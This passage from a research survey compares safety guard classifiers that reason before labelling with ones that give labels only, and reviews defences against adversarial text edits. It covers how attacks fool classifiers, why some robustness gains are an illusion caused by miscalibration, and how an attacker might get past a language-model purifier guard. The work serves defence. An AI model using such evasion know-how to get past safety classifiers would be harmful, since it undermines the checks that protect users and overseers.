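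| Test set | Labels only | Reasoning first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix requests | 88.5 | 88.2 | −0.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 requests | 84.2 | 83.8 | −0.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation requests | 72.4 | 79.3 | +6.9 |
| SimpleSafetyTests requests | 100.0 | 99.0 | −1.0 |
| ToxicChat requests | 71.7 | 72.5 | +0.8 |
| XSTest responses | 87.9 | 93.8 | +5.9 |
| JailbreakBench responses | 86.1 | 85.0 | −1.1 |
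| WildGuardMix responses | 77.1 | 78.5 | +1.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 responses | 81.2 | 77.0 | −4.2 |
| Average | 83.2 | 84.1 | +0.9 |

Two test sets account for the whole gain. On the other seven, reasoning lowered the score by an average of 0.7 points. Sreedhar and colleagues describe the two sets as harder and adversarial, but one of them, XSTest, mainly checks whether a model overreacts to alarming words in harmless requests, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process, rather than whether it resists disguised requests.

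The average gain is also small enough for chance to have contributed. Reasoning models trained on four different samples of 5,000 examples had average scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. But the gain was larger in a second model, Gemma-3-4B, whose average rose from 80.7 to 83.0, with improvements on six of the nine sets.

Reasoning helped the Llama model more when the rules were new. The CoSA benchmark supplies policies that can contradict those in training, for example by allowing slurs in a game. Reasoning raised the model's CoSA score from 81.8 to 88.2. This fits the expectation, which Na shares, that reasoning is more useful when a classifier has to apply several rules than when it makes a familiar judgement.

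### No gain in smaller models

The strongest evidence against reasoning comes from a single-author preprint by Na, dated June 2026. Na trained each model on 127,465 examples with correct labels and a written chain of thought, and trained a labels-only version on the same examples with the reasoning removed. Each score is an average over three training runs.

| Model | Parameters | Reasoning first | Labels only |
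|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

The difference for Llama is much smaller than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points. T5 did much worse with reasoning. Na suggests that exposure bias may be the cause. In training, a model predicts each word after a correct explanation, but at test time it has to continue from its own explanation, which may be faulty. Na treats the T5 result as supporting evidence only.

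ModernBERT is a newer BERT-style model that labels the input in one pass, without generating any reasoning. It beat both reasoning models, but its architecture and pretraining also differ from theirs, so its score shows only that a small labels-only classifier can be good enough.

In Na's main comparison, each model went through the training data once, which may be too little to learn to write good explanations. GuardReasoner-1B, an earlier model trained on the same examples with an additional stage for difficult cases, scored 82.05, which is 0.6 points above Na's labels-only Llama. However, a labels-only model might also have improved with more training.

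The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found small average differences in Llama models, with gains in the larger ones, as in the earlier experiments with human-written explanations. But the studies also used different training data, explanations and test sets, so model size may not be the reason for the gains.

Na also calls the labels-only classifier "robust", mostly meaning robust to wrong labels in the training data. With 30% of the training labels wrong, one ModernBERT run's score fell only from 83.04 to 80.56. That experiment compared ModernBERT with a labels-only T5, so it doesn't show how wrong labels affect a reasoning model.

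When the threshold allowed each classifier to flag 1% of harmless items, ModernBERT caught 44.8% of harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The reasoning guard's confidence scores cluster near 0 and 1, so they rank borderline cases poorly. The two classifiers also have different architectures, so the gap may not be due to reasoning. Na did not test any classifier on text edited to fool it.

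### Does the verdict come before the reasoning?

Na argues from two measurements that a guard's verdict is fixed before it generates its reasoning. In one, the reasoning guard generated its reasoning several times for each input, and the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs.

However, resampling doesn't measure how often reasoning changes the verdict that the model would give without it. If a model would mislabel an input without reasoning, but its reasoning corrected the error every time, the resampled verdicts would all agree even though each one depended on the reasoning. The 5.08% figure therefore shows that the verdicts are consistent, which is what Na's explanation predicts but also what reliable reasoning would produce.

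Na also trained a probe to read the verdict from the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning, then applied it to earlier states. The probe's average confidence that an input was harmful was about 0.67 both early and late in the reasoning. This is better evidence that the model reaches its verdict early, but the average can stay the same while confidence rises for some inputs and falls for others. The earlier caution about reading answers with probes also applies.

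Results from another kind of guard suggest that a verdict can differ from the reasoning before it. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained a model called ARBITER to write the best case that a request is safe, the best case that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two before giving a label. Human annotators checked 200 requests and found that the comparison agreed with the label about 85% of the time.

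The labels were probably more accurate than the comparisons. The comparison was correct in about 80% of these cases. Based on ARBITER's error rates on the full test set, about 86% of its labels would be correct on a sample like this one, where half the requests are safe and half are unsafe.

ARBITER's training may explain the difference. The untrained base model wrote the two cases and the comparison without seeing the correct label, so some comparisons in the training data favoured the wrong side, but the label that followed was always correct. ARBITER could therefore learn to override such comparisons, although the researchers added a training term to make the comparison and the label agree.

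### Training on rationales or writing them?

If rationales help a model learn better features, the gain should remain when the model gives only a label. Sreedhar and colleagues tested this with a dual-mode model, trained to reason first on half of the examples and to give only labels on the other half. A marker in the prompt selected the mode, so they could test the same weights both ways.

| Model and test | Trained on labels only | Dual-mode, immediate answer | Dual-mode, reasoning first |
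|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, standard tests | 83.2 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| Llama 8B, new policies | 84.5 | 85.5 | 86.8 |
| Gemma 4B, standard tests | 80.7 | 81.6 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 4B, new policies | 83.1 | 83.1 | 83.5 |

On the standard tests, the Llama model kept all of its gain without writing reasoning, which supports the better-features explanation. But it kept less than half of its gain on new policies, and Gemma kept less than half on the standard tests. This suggests that writing the reasoning can help too. Most of these differences are only one or two points.

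Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, removed the written reasoning more gradually. Their model, CoLaGuard, first learned to write a full explanation before the label. They then replaced the explanation one step at a time with *latent* steps, in which the model passes internal activations back to itself instead of writing words. Because the model had learned to read word vectors, they mixed its last internal state h with a weighted average e of the vectors for likely next words:

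next input = 0.6h + 0.4e

A small additional network then adjusted the result. The finished 8-billion-parameter model takes six latent steps and outputs only the labels. Its average F1 was 83.78, compared with 83.77 for GuardReasoner-8B, which writes its explanation in full. So writing out the explanation seems unnecessary, at least on these tests.

Sai and colleagues then reduced the number of latent steps in the trained model:

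| Latent steps | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 80.92 | 82.31 | 82.43 | 83.78 |

The steps add up to 2.9 points, but the gain may not come from extra computation. This version was trained with six steps, so removing them may hurt performance simply because the model was never trained to answer without them.

With no latent steps, Sai and colleagues' model scores 5.4 points higher than Llama Guard 3, a labels-only guard. They credit this score to training on explanations. But Llama Guard 3 was trained on different data, and the study has no labels-only model trained on the same examples, so it can't measure how much the explanations contributed.

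ARBITER shows how much the training method can affect such comparisons. Standard fine-tuning averages the loss over every word of the output. ARBITER's output includes up to 88 tokens of reasoning and only a few for the label, so the label has little weight. Islam and colleagues instead averaged the loss within each part of the output and combined the parts:

loss = L(label) + L(evidence) + 0.5 L(winner) + 0.1 L(reasoning) + 0.1 L(format) + 0.2 L(alignment)

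The "evidence" is a list of harmful phrases the model gives after the label, the "winner" is a preliminary verdict, and "alignment" is the term that ties the reasoning to the verdict. The researchers trained each model on one of three datasets and tested it on all three. The table shows average F1 scores separately for the training dataset and the other two.

| Reasoning | Loss | Same dataset | Other datasets |
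|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 84.4 | 75.3 |
| Ordinary | Standard | 74.5 | 67.3 |
| Safe and unsafe cases | Standard | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| Ordinary | By part | 86.4 | 75.1 |
| Safe and unsafe cases | By part | 86.0 | 76.8 |

With standard training, both kinds of reasoning made the classifier considerably worse. With the new loss, ARBITER beat the model without reasoning by about 1.6 points. But the researchers didn't train the model without reasoning with the new loss, which might have improved it too, since it also had to write evidence phrases and formatting around its label. The gain could come from the loss, the reasoning or both.

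Considering both sides did help on unfamiliar data. With the new loss, it scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary reasoning on the other datasets, but 0.4 points lower on the same dataset. Similarly, the earlier prompts that explained every possible label raised accuracy on challenge sets but often lowered it on ordinary ones.

In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, the same researchers (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) then trained LR-Guard, a version of ARBITER that doesn't write out the two cases. They appended 32 learned tokens to each request: eight for the safe case, eight for the unsafe case and 16 for the comparison. LR-Guard processes all the tokens in one pass and was trained to make their internal states resemble ARBITER's. It scored higher than ARBITER in six of the nine combinations of training and test data,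 though the average difference was only 0.2 points.

To check whether these tokens affect the label, the researchers replaced the tokens' internal states with those from another request. States from a request with the same correct label raised the model's confidence in that label on average, while states from one with the opposite label generally lowered it. The tokens therefore influence the decision, but they may encode an early decision rather than a comparison of two cases.

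### Adversarial and ordinary prompts

Overall F1 can hide a difference in how classifiers handle adversarial prompts. *Reflect-Guard* (2026) compares a guard that reasons explicitly with a baseline model on WildGuardTest, and gives separate results for adversarial and ordinary prompts.

| Measure | Baseline model | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on adversarial prompts | 51.3 | 92.1 |
| F1 on ordinary prompts | 86.7 | 88.2 |
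| F1 on all prompts | 77.0 | 84.2 |

The reasoning guard caught 40.8 points more of the harmful adversarial prompts, while its F1 on ordinary prompts was 1.5 points higher. These scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from reasoning first.

The higher recall may not mean that the reasoning guard was better at recognising disguised requests, since a guard that flags everything has a recall of 100%. The reasoning guard's precision on all prompts was 9.8 points lower than the baseline's, so it flagged more harmless prompts too. Lowering the baseline's flagging threshold might produce a similar trade-off. A fair comparison would set both guards to the same false-positive rate on harmless adversarial prompts.

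Some of the test sets used by Sreedhar and colleagues also allow a rough comparison between adversarial and simpler prompts. JailbreakBench is built around attempts to get past a model's safety training, and one part of the DynaGuard benchmark tests protection against prompt injection, meaning attempts to override a model's instructions. Sreedhar and colleagues describe the Aegis 2.0 prompts as simpler. Each cell gives F1 with labels only and with reasoning first.

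| Test set | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: prompt injection | 92.0 → 89.0 | 82.6 → 91.6 |
| Adversarial: JailbreakBench responses | 86.1 → 85.0 | 82.7 → 87.1 |
| Simpler: Aegis 2.0 requests | 84.2 → 83.8 | 82.7 → 82.8 |
| Simpler: Aegis 2.0 responses | 81.2 → 77.0 | 77.7 → 77.4 |

Gemma improved substantially on the adversarial sets and hardly changed on the simpler ones, which is what we would expect if reasoning helps against attacks. Llama got worse on all four sets. Its result on JailbreakBench is not very stable, though, because the dual-mode Llama model scored higher when it reasoned first (89.6) than when it answered immediately (87.3).

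Even if reasoning helps with adversarial prompts, the model may not need to write it out. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests, ARBITER caught 96.15% of the harmful ones and LR-Guard caught 96.70%. Neither study tested a labels-only model trained from the same base model on that set.

All of these results come from fixed collections of prompts. Nobody searched for inputs that would fool the particular guard under test, and Sai and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work. The studies also don't give scores for the same requests undisguised, so they can't show whether reasoning makes a guard's score fall less when requests are disguised.

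## How do the gains compare with other defences?

Several other defences have larger measured gains against word substitution than any rationale-first model, and one family of defences comes with a proof of robustness. Selectors trained on the attack beat adversarially trained full-context models by about 1.6 points against inserted sentences in the head-to-head test described earlier. Other comparisons are indirect because the main studies of rival defences don't include rationale-first models. Some of the largest gains in those studies are doubtful, because a defence can make an attack's search fail without making the classifier harder to fool.

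### Adversarial training

The simplest version, described earlier, adds attacked texts to the training data, which the experimenter gets by running an attack on an ordinary classifier. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, did this with DeepWordBug, which changes characters within words. Their classifier was DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, and the texts were sentences from film reviews. They then ran DeepWordBug and three word-substitution attacks on the classifier trained with the attacked texts.

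| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, trained on DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 87.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 37.4% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 26.1% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 22.4% |
| BAE | 31.4% | 34.7% |

The gain was 17 points against the attack used in training but only 3 to 6 points against the others. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained BERT with one to four attacked copies of each example, and the benefit levelled off at about three copies.

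A second version perturbs the word vectors (embeddings) instead of the text, as Li and colleagues did for AT-BMC. The experimenter computes which direction would raise the loss most, moves the vectors slightly in that direction, and repeats this a few times within a set distance. This avoids running a slow text attack, but the moved vectors rarely correspond to real words, which may explain why the gains are small. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) tested three methods of this kind (PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT) alongside other defences on six datasets. The table gives their results for BERT on SST2, another set of film-review sentences. TextBugger, like DeepWordBug, can misspell words.

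| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 6.6% | 28.1% |
| PGD | 92.6% | 8.7% | 34.3% |
| FreeLB | 92.0% | 8.6% | 31.8% |
| TAVAT | 92.6% | 10.7% | 34.3% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.2% | 15.5% | 39.4% |
| High-temperature training | 91.7% | 41.6% | 50.9% |
| High-temperature training, adjusted | 91.8% | 43.3% | 53.3% |

Perturbing embeddings raised accuracy under TextFooler by at most about 4 percentage points, and it made training 2.6 to 6.3 times slower in a test with RoBERTa. On a second set of film reviews, one such method, PGD, lowered DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 9.9% to 5.4%. Label smoothing, which trains the classifier to be less certain of its labels, did somewhat better and added almost no training time. High-temperature training did best by far, but its figures need closer examination.

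### Gains that disappear after recalibration

A classifier gives each label c a score l_c and converts the scores to probabilities:

p_c = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T).

The temperature T is normally 1. High-temperature training sets it to 10, say, so the model has to push its scores much further apart to reach the same confidence. (The "adjusted" version adds half the entropy of the probabilities to the temperature. With two labels the entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35 and the two versions are nearly the same.)

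Returning the temperature to 1 after training leaves a very confident classifier, which interferes with attacks like TextFooler. Suppose a review's two scores are 4 and 1, which gives a confidence of 95%, and deleting an influential word changes them to 3 and 2. Confidence falls to 73%, so the attacker knows the word matters. If every score is ten times larger, the same deletion only lowers confidence from almost 100% to 99.995%. The attacker learns much less about which words to change, even though the label would flip at the same point.

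Raina and colleagues showed this by sharpening an ordinary DeBERTa classifier's probabilities without changing any of its labels. Its accuracy under TextFooler appeared to rise from 17.8% to 54.4%, a gain they call an "illusion of robustness". They then searched for edits on a copy with its probabilities rescaled to a sensible range. Applying those edits to the sharpened classifier brought its accuracy back to 17.8%.

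High-temperature training gives some real protection. With a training temperature of 200 and rescaling before the attack, Raina and colleagues found that accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, while clean accuracy fell by one point. On the same film reviews, also with a DeBERTa model, Wang and Lin report a rise from 9.9% to 47.8%, but they don't mention rescaling before the attack in their description of the experiments. Because the training set-ups differ, this doesn't show how much of their 38-point gain is illusory, but it is safer to treat their best figures as upper limits.

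Wang and colleagues' own defence, PuRe, also needs no attacked examples. It finds the dominant direction v among a text's word vectors at the end of the network and removes it from each of them:

X ← X − (Xv)vᵀ,

where each row of X is a word's vector. The idea is that attacks exploit a few dominant directions. On SST2, PuRe raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 30.4% and cost 1.2 points of clean accuracy. It uses a randomised method to find v, and an exact calculation reduced the accuracy under attack to 24.5%. Some of the protection may therefore come from noise in the classifier's answers, which an attacker could reduce by repeating queries. On Qwen2.5, a newer generative model, PuRe gained only 3.4 points.

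The same problem could distort future tests of selectors. Deleting words that the selector already drops would give TextFooler little information, so high accuracy under attack could reflect a stalled search rather than robustness.

### Certified defences

A certified defence proves that no edit of an allowed kind can change the label. One approach, interval bound propagation, computes a range for every value inside the network as each word varies over a list of synonyms. If the correct label scores highest throughout the final range, no combination of those synonyms can change it. The ranges tend to be too wide to prove this, and training the network to keep them narrow can reduce its accuracy on unedited text. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025), this training lowered a recurrent network's accuracy on unedited IMDB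 film reviews from 89.1% to 77.6%.

*Randomised smoothing* scales better, because it treats the classifier as a black box and takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of the text. *CluCERT* (2025) writes the result as

g(x) = the label c that maximises P[f(T(x)) = c],

where f is an ordinary classifier and T(x) is a randomly altered copy of x. If most words in each copy are hidden and the attacker has changed only a few, most copies contain few or none of the changes. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies the method to search ranking, uses this argument.

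The six-word beer review "Clear, golden, bright and very pleasant" shows how the vote becomes a proof. There are 15 possible copies that keep two of the words and hide the other four, including "golden … pleasant" and "and very". If the classifier labels 14 of them positive and only "and very" negative, the vote is 14 to 1.

If an attacker replaces any one word with anything else, only the 5 of the 15 copies that contain that word change. Even if all five switch from positive to negative, the vote is still 9 to 6, so the label cannot change. Replacing two words changes the 9 copies that contain at least one of them, and in the worst case the vote becomes 5 to 10, so the proof covers only one changed word.

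In general, for a text of n words with k kept in each copy, changing d words affects a share of the copies equal to

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. With two labels, the proof works if the winning label's share of the vote is above ½ + Δ. For a 145-word review with 14 words kept, five changes can affect at most 40% of the copies, so the winner needs more than 90% of the vote. With 29 words kept, five changes can affect 68%, and even a unanimous vote proves nothing.

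Hiding more text therefore extends the guarantee but makes each copy harder to classify. *MaskPure* (2024) gives figures for RanMASK, a defence of this kind, on news articles. As the share of words hidden in each copy rose from 40% to 90%, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.1% and the median guarantee rose from one changed word to five. Long texts also have too many possible copies to check, so the defender runs the classifier on each copy in a sample, and the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

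Random deletion can protect against inserted words, which masking at fixed positions doesn't directly cover because insertion changes the number of words. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that certified language models against added text in this way. Suppose each copy of a review drops each word independently with probability 0.9. If an attacker inserts the five words "My car is very filthy", all five disappear from 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the copies, and those copies are distributed exactly like copies of the original. If the correct label wins at least 85% of the vote on the original review, it must still win more than half (0.59 × 0.85 = 0.502) after any five-word insertion. However, the classifier then has to be right 85% of the time from, on average, a tenth of the review. *AdaptDel* (2025) develops this approach with an adaptable deletion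 rate.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) provides proofs for four kinds of edit: substitution, insertion, deletion and reordering. The method matches its random changes to the kind of edit, for example by shuffling words for reordering and adding noise to the word vectors for insertion. The paper reports an average certified accuracy of 81.7%, which is the share of texts that the vote labels correctly with a guarantee of the required size.

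A guarantee that covers changes to a few words doesn't ensure high accuracy against an attack that can change more, such as TextFooler. Bouri and Saoud compared defences against TextFooler for BERT on IMDB.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| SAFER (vote over copies with synonyms) | 93.5% | 9.5% |
| RanMASK (vote over masked copies) | 93.2% | 22.0% |
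| FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.0% |
| FreeLB++ (a stronger version of FreeLB) | 93.2% | 45.3% |
| Text-CRS | 91.5% | 84.4% |
| Growth bound matrices | 92.1% | 90.6% |

RanMASK finished behind FreeLB, even though only RanMASK has a guarantee. The last row is Bouri and Saoud's own method. It computes a matrix M that bounds how strongly each input value can affect each output, and training penalises the sum of M's entries. If an attack changes each input j by δⱼ, output i changes by at most Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|.

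The paper also claims 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, 16.7 points above interval bound propagation. Those numbers match the recurrent network's accuracy under one search attack, and two other attacks lowered its accuracy to 76.8% and 77.8%. The 84.3% is therefore probably an ordinary accuracy under attack, not a proven minimum. The 90.6% in the table is remarkable, but training a classifier to react less to each word could also weaken the signal TextFooler uses. Rescaling the probabilities before the attack would help check this.

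### Learned selection and random masking

A selector and a random mask both hide most of the text, but only random masking gives a robustness guarantee. Random masking hides words regardless of what they are, so the defender can calculate in advance how many masked copies any edit will appear in. A selector's choice depends on the text, so changing a single word can alter the whole selection, and limiting the rationale's length doesn't limit the damage.

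Random masking provides a guarantee, but it is as likely to hide evidence as to hide the attack. One of the 15 masked copies of the six-word review contained only "and very". A good selector would always keep "bright" or "pleasant", and would need only one prediction. It would also produce a single rationale that a person could read, which a vote over hundreds of fragments does not.

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, so it can be combined with models that explain before they predict. A defender could give each randomly masked copy to a selector and predictor, or to a model that writes out its reasoning, and take a vote on the label. The proof would still hold, because it depends only on how many copies the edit affects. But the guarantee would come entirely from the vote, and a reasoning model would have to write an explanation for every copy.

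### Purification

Purification rewrites the input before classification to remove the attacker's changes. A spelling checker that turns "horrib1e" back into "horrible" is a simple example. Newer methods use language models, which can also look for words that don't fit their context.

*ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that writes a chain of thought, to detect whether someone has tampered with a text, write a cleaned version, and explain the changes. The prompt tells the model to look for odd characters and misspellings, then unusual synonyms and added words, then strange sentence structure or hidden commands, and finally shifts in meaning. A second model, GPT-3.5-turbo, labels the cleaned version.

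The guard gives a rationale before the classifier predicts a label, but the rationale is about the attack. In one example, the attack added the word "unfortunately" to the end of a favourable film review. The guard removed the word and explained that it had injected negativity into an otherwise positive statement. The guard didn't explain why the review was positive, and the classifier receives only the cleaned text.

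The attacks came from PromptAttack, which has a language model write the altered text, either from instructions alone or with a few examples. The table gives the attack success rate without and with the guard.

| Dataset | Instructions only | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 56.0% → 40.9% | 75.2% → 48.6% |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 34.3% → 13.2% | 36.1% → 10.3% |
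| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 21.5% → 18.6% | 17.3% → 14.0% |
| Average of the three | 37.3% → 24.2% | 42.9% → 24.3% |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 38.7% → 30.1% | – |

The guard helped in every test, but at least 40% of attacks on SST-2 still succeeded. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that LLAMOS, an earlier purifier that doesn't explain its changes, did better on that dataset.

Guan and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack. The attacks targeted GPT-3.5-turbo, and the guard then cleaned the resulting text. An attacker who knew about the guard could favour edits that look natural to DeepSeek-Reasoner, or insert a sentence that gives it a plausible reason to rewrite the genuine evidence. Guan and colleagues accept that attacks aimed at the model's blind spots might get through.

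The study also reports no accuracy on unaltered text, so it is unclear how much false alarms would reduce it. In one successful case, a mostly warm review of a sad film complained about the ending and then concluded "except for that, I hate the movie". The guard correctly flagged "hate" as a substitution and changed it to "love". But a guard that makes this kind of change determines the label itself, and it would reverse the meaning of a review whose author really meant the negative ending.

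The study also doesn't show that reasoning caused the gain. Guan and colleagues built a version without chain of thought, but used it only to compare explanations. Annotators rated the reasoning version's explanations as clearer, and at least one of the two annotators would have trusted that version on 72.5% of 40 examples, against 42.5% for the version without reasoning. Comparing the two versions' attack success rates would show whether reasoning improves the defence as well as the explanations. Another useful baseline would be DeepSeek-Reasoner labelling the reviews directly, since it is a stronger model than the one it protects.

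Purification can also repair a classifier's instructions. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) attacked prompts such as "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text" and asked Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 to restore the wording before using it. This removed 42% of the relative loss of accuracy on average, and 59% when they fine-tuned the models for the task and repeated the repair up to five times. Replacing the most important words with more predictable ones instead increased the loss by 16%, so making text look more normal doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the original.

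MaskPure combines purification with voting. It hides random words, has a language model fill the gaps, and classifies the results. With 60% of the words hidden, refilling the gaps did not improve on RanMASK's guarantee. The median guarantee on news articles covered two changed words for both methods, and MaskPure was less accurate, at 94.0% compared with 95.7% for RanMASK.

### Comparing the defences

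Only figures from the same test can rank defences directly, and there are four such groups in the final table:

- **BERT on SST2 under TextFooler:** perturbed embeddings, high-temperature training and PuRe. The figures come from two studies that trained their models separately. PGD scored 8.7% in one and 12.6% in the other, so differences of a few points mean little.
- **DeBERTa on film-review sentences:** training on attacked text, and high-temperature training after rescaling.
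- **BERT on IMDB under TextFooler:** RanMASK, Text-CRS and growth bound matrices.
- **Edited copies of the claim or question, inserted into passages:** selectors trained on the attack and adversarially trained full-context models.

Gains from different groups are not comparable, even where the attack has the same name. For example, TextFooler can change many more words in a full IMDB review than in a single sentence. ExplainableGuard shares SST-2 with the first group, but it was tested against a different attack on a different model, and its success rates can't be converted to accuracy because the clean scores are missing. The selectors trained on unmodified text share three datasets with the fourth group, but they were tested with sentences inserted at different positions. The results for written explanations come from fixed challenge sets or harmful requests, so they don't measure a drop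 under attack. AT-BMC is not included because it predicts the label before it explains.

The gain is the change in accuracy under attack compared with the undefended model, in points, unless the cell gives another measure.

| Defence | Attacks tested or covered | Typical gain | Clean accuracy lost | Cost at test time | Must know the attack? | Adaptive testing | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
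| Training on attacked text | Character changes and word substitution | 17 on the trained attack, 3–6 on others | 1.8 | None | Yes | Yes, with rescaled probabilities | No |
| Training on perturbed embeddings | Word substitution, misspelling | 2–6 | From a gain of 1.1 to a loss of 1.6 | None | No | Yes, in one study | No |
| High-temperature training | Word substitution, misspelling | 37 reported; 8 after rescaling in another test | 0–1 | None | No | Yes, in one study | No |
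| PuRe | Word substitution, misspelling | 24 | 1.2 | 1.1 times | No | Queries to the defended model only | No |
| RanMASK | Word substitution | 12 | None on IMDB; more with heavy masking | One prediction per copy | No | Proof covers any attacker within its limit | Up to 5 words for the median news article |
| Text-CRS | Substitution, insertion, deletion, reordering | 74 | 0.6 | One prediction per copy | The kind of edit | Proof covers any attacker within its limit | Yes, within a set size of edit |
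| Growth bound matrices | Word substitution | 80 | 0 | None | No | Queries to the defended model only | Bound on output changes; certified accuracy unclear |
| ExplainableGuard | Mixed edits by a language model | Attack success rate 13–19 lower on short texts | Not reported | One long reasoning call | No | No | No |
| Selector, trained on unmodified text | Inserted sentences | From −28 to +30 | From a gain of 1.6 to a loss of 21.7 | A second network | No | Against the rationale, not the label | No |
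| Selector, trained on the attack | Inserted sentences | 10 | 0–1 | A second network | Yes | Rewritten sentences only | No |
| Prompted model that explains first | Fixed challenge sets | 2–7 on those sets | From a gain of 3.5 to a loss of 7.7 | A written explanation | No | No | No |
| Longer reasoning | Planted instructions | About 40 for one model | Not compared | Up to 16,000 tokens | No | People attacked one model directly | No |
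| Guard classifier that reasons first | Harmful requests, some disguised | 0–2 points of F1 | Not separated from F1 | A written explanation | No | No | No |
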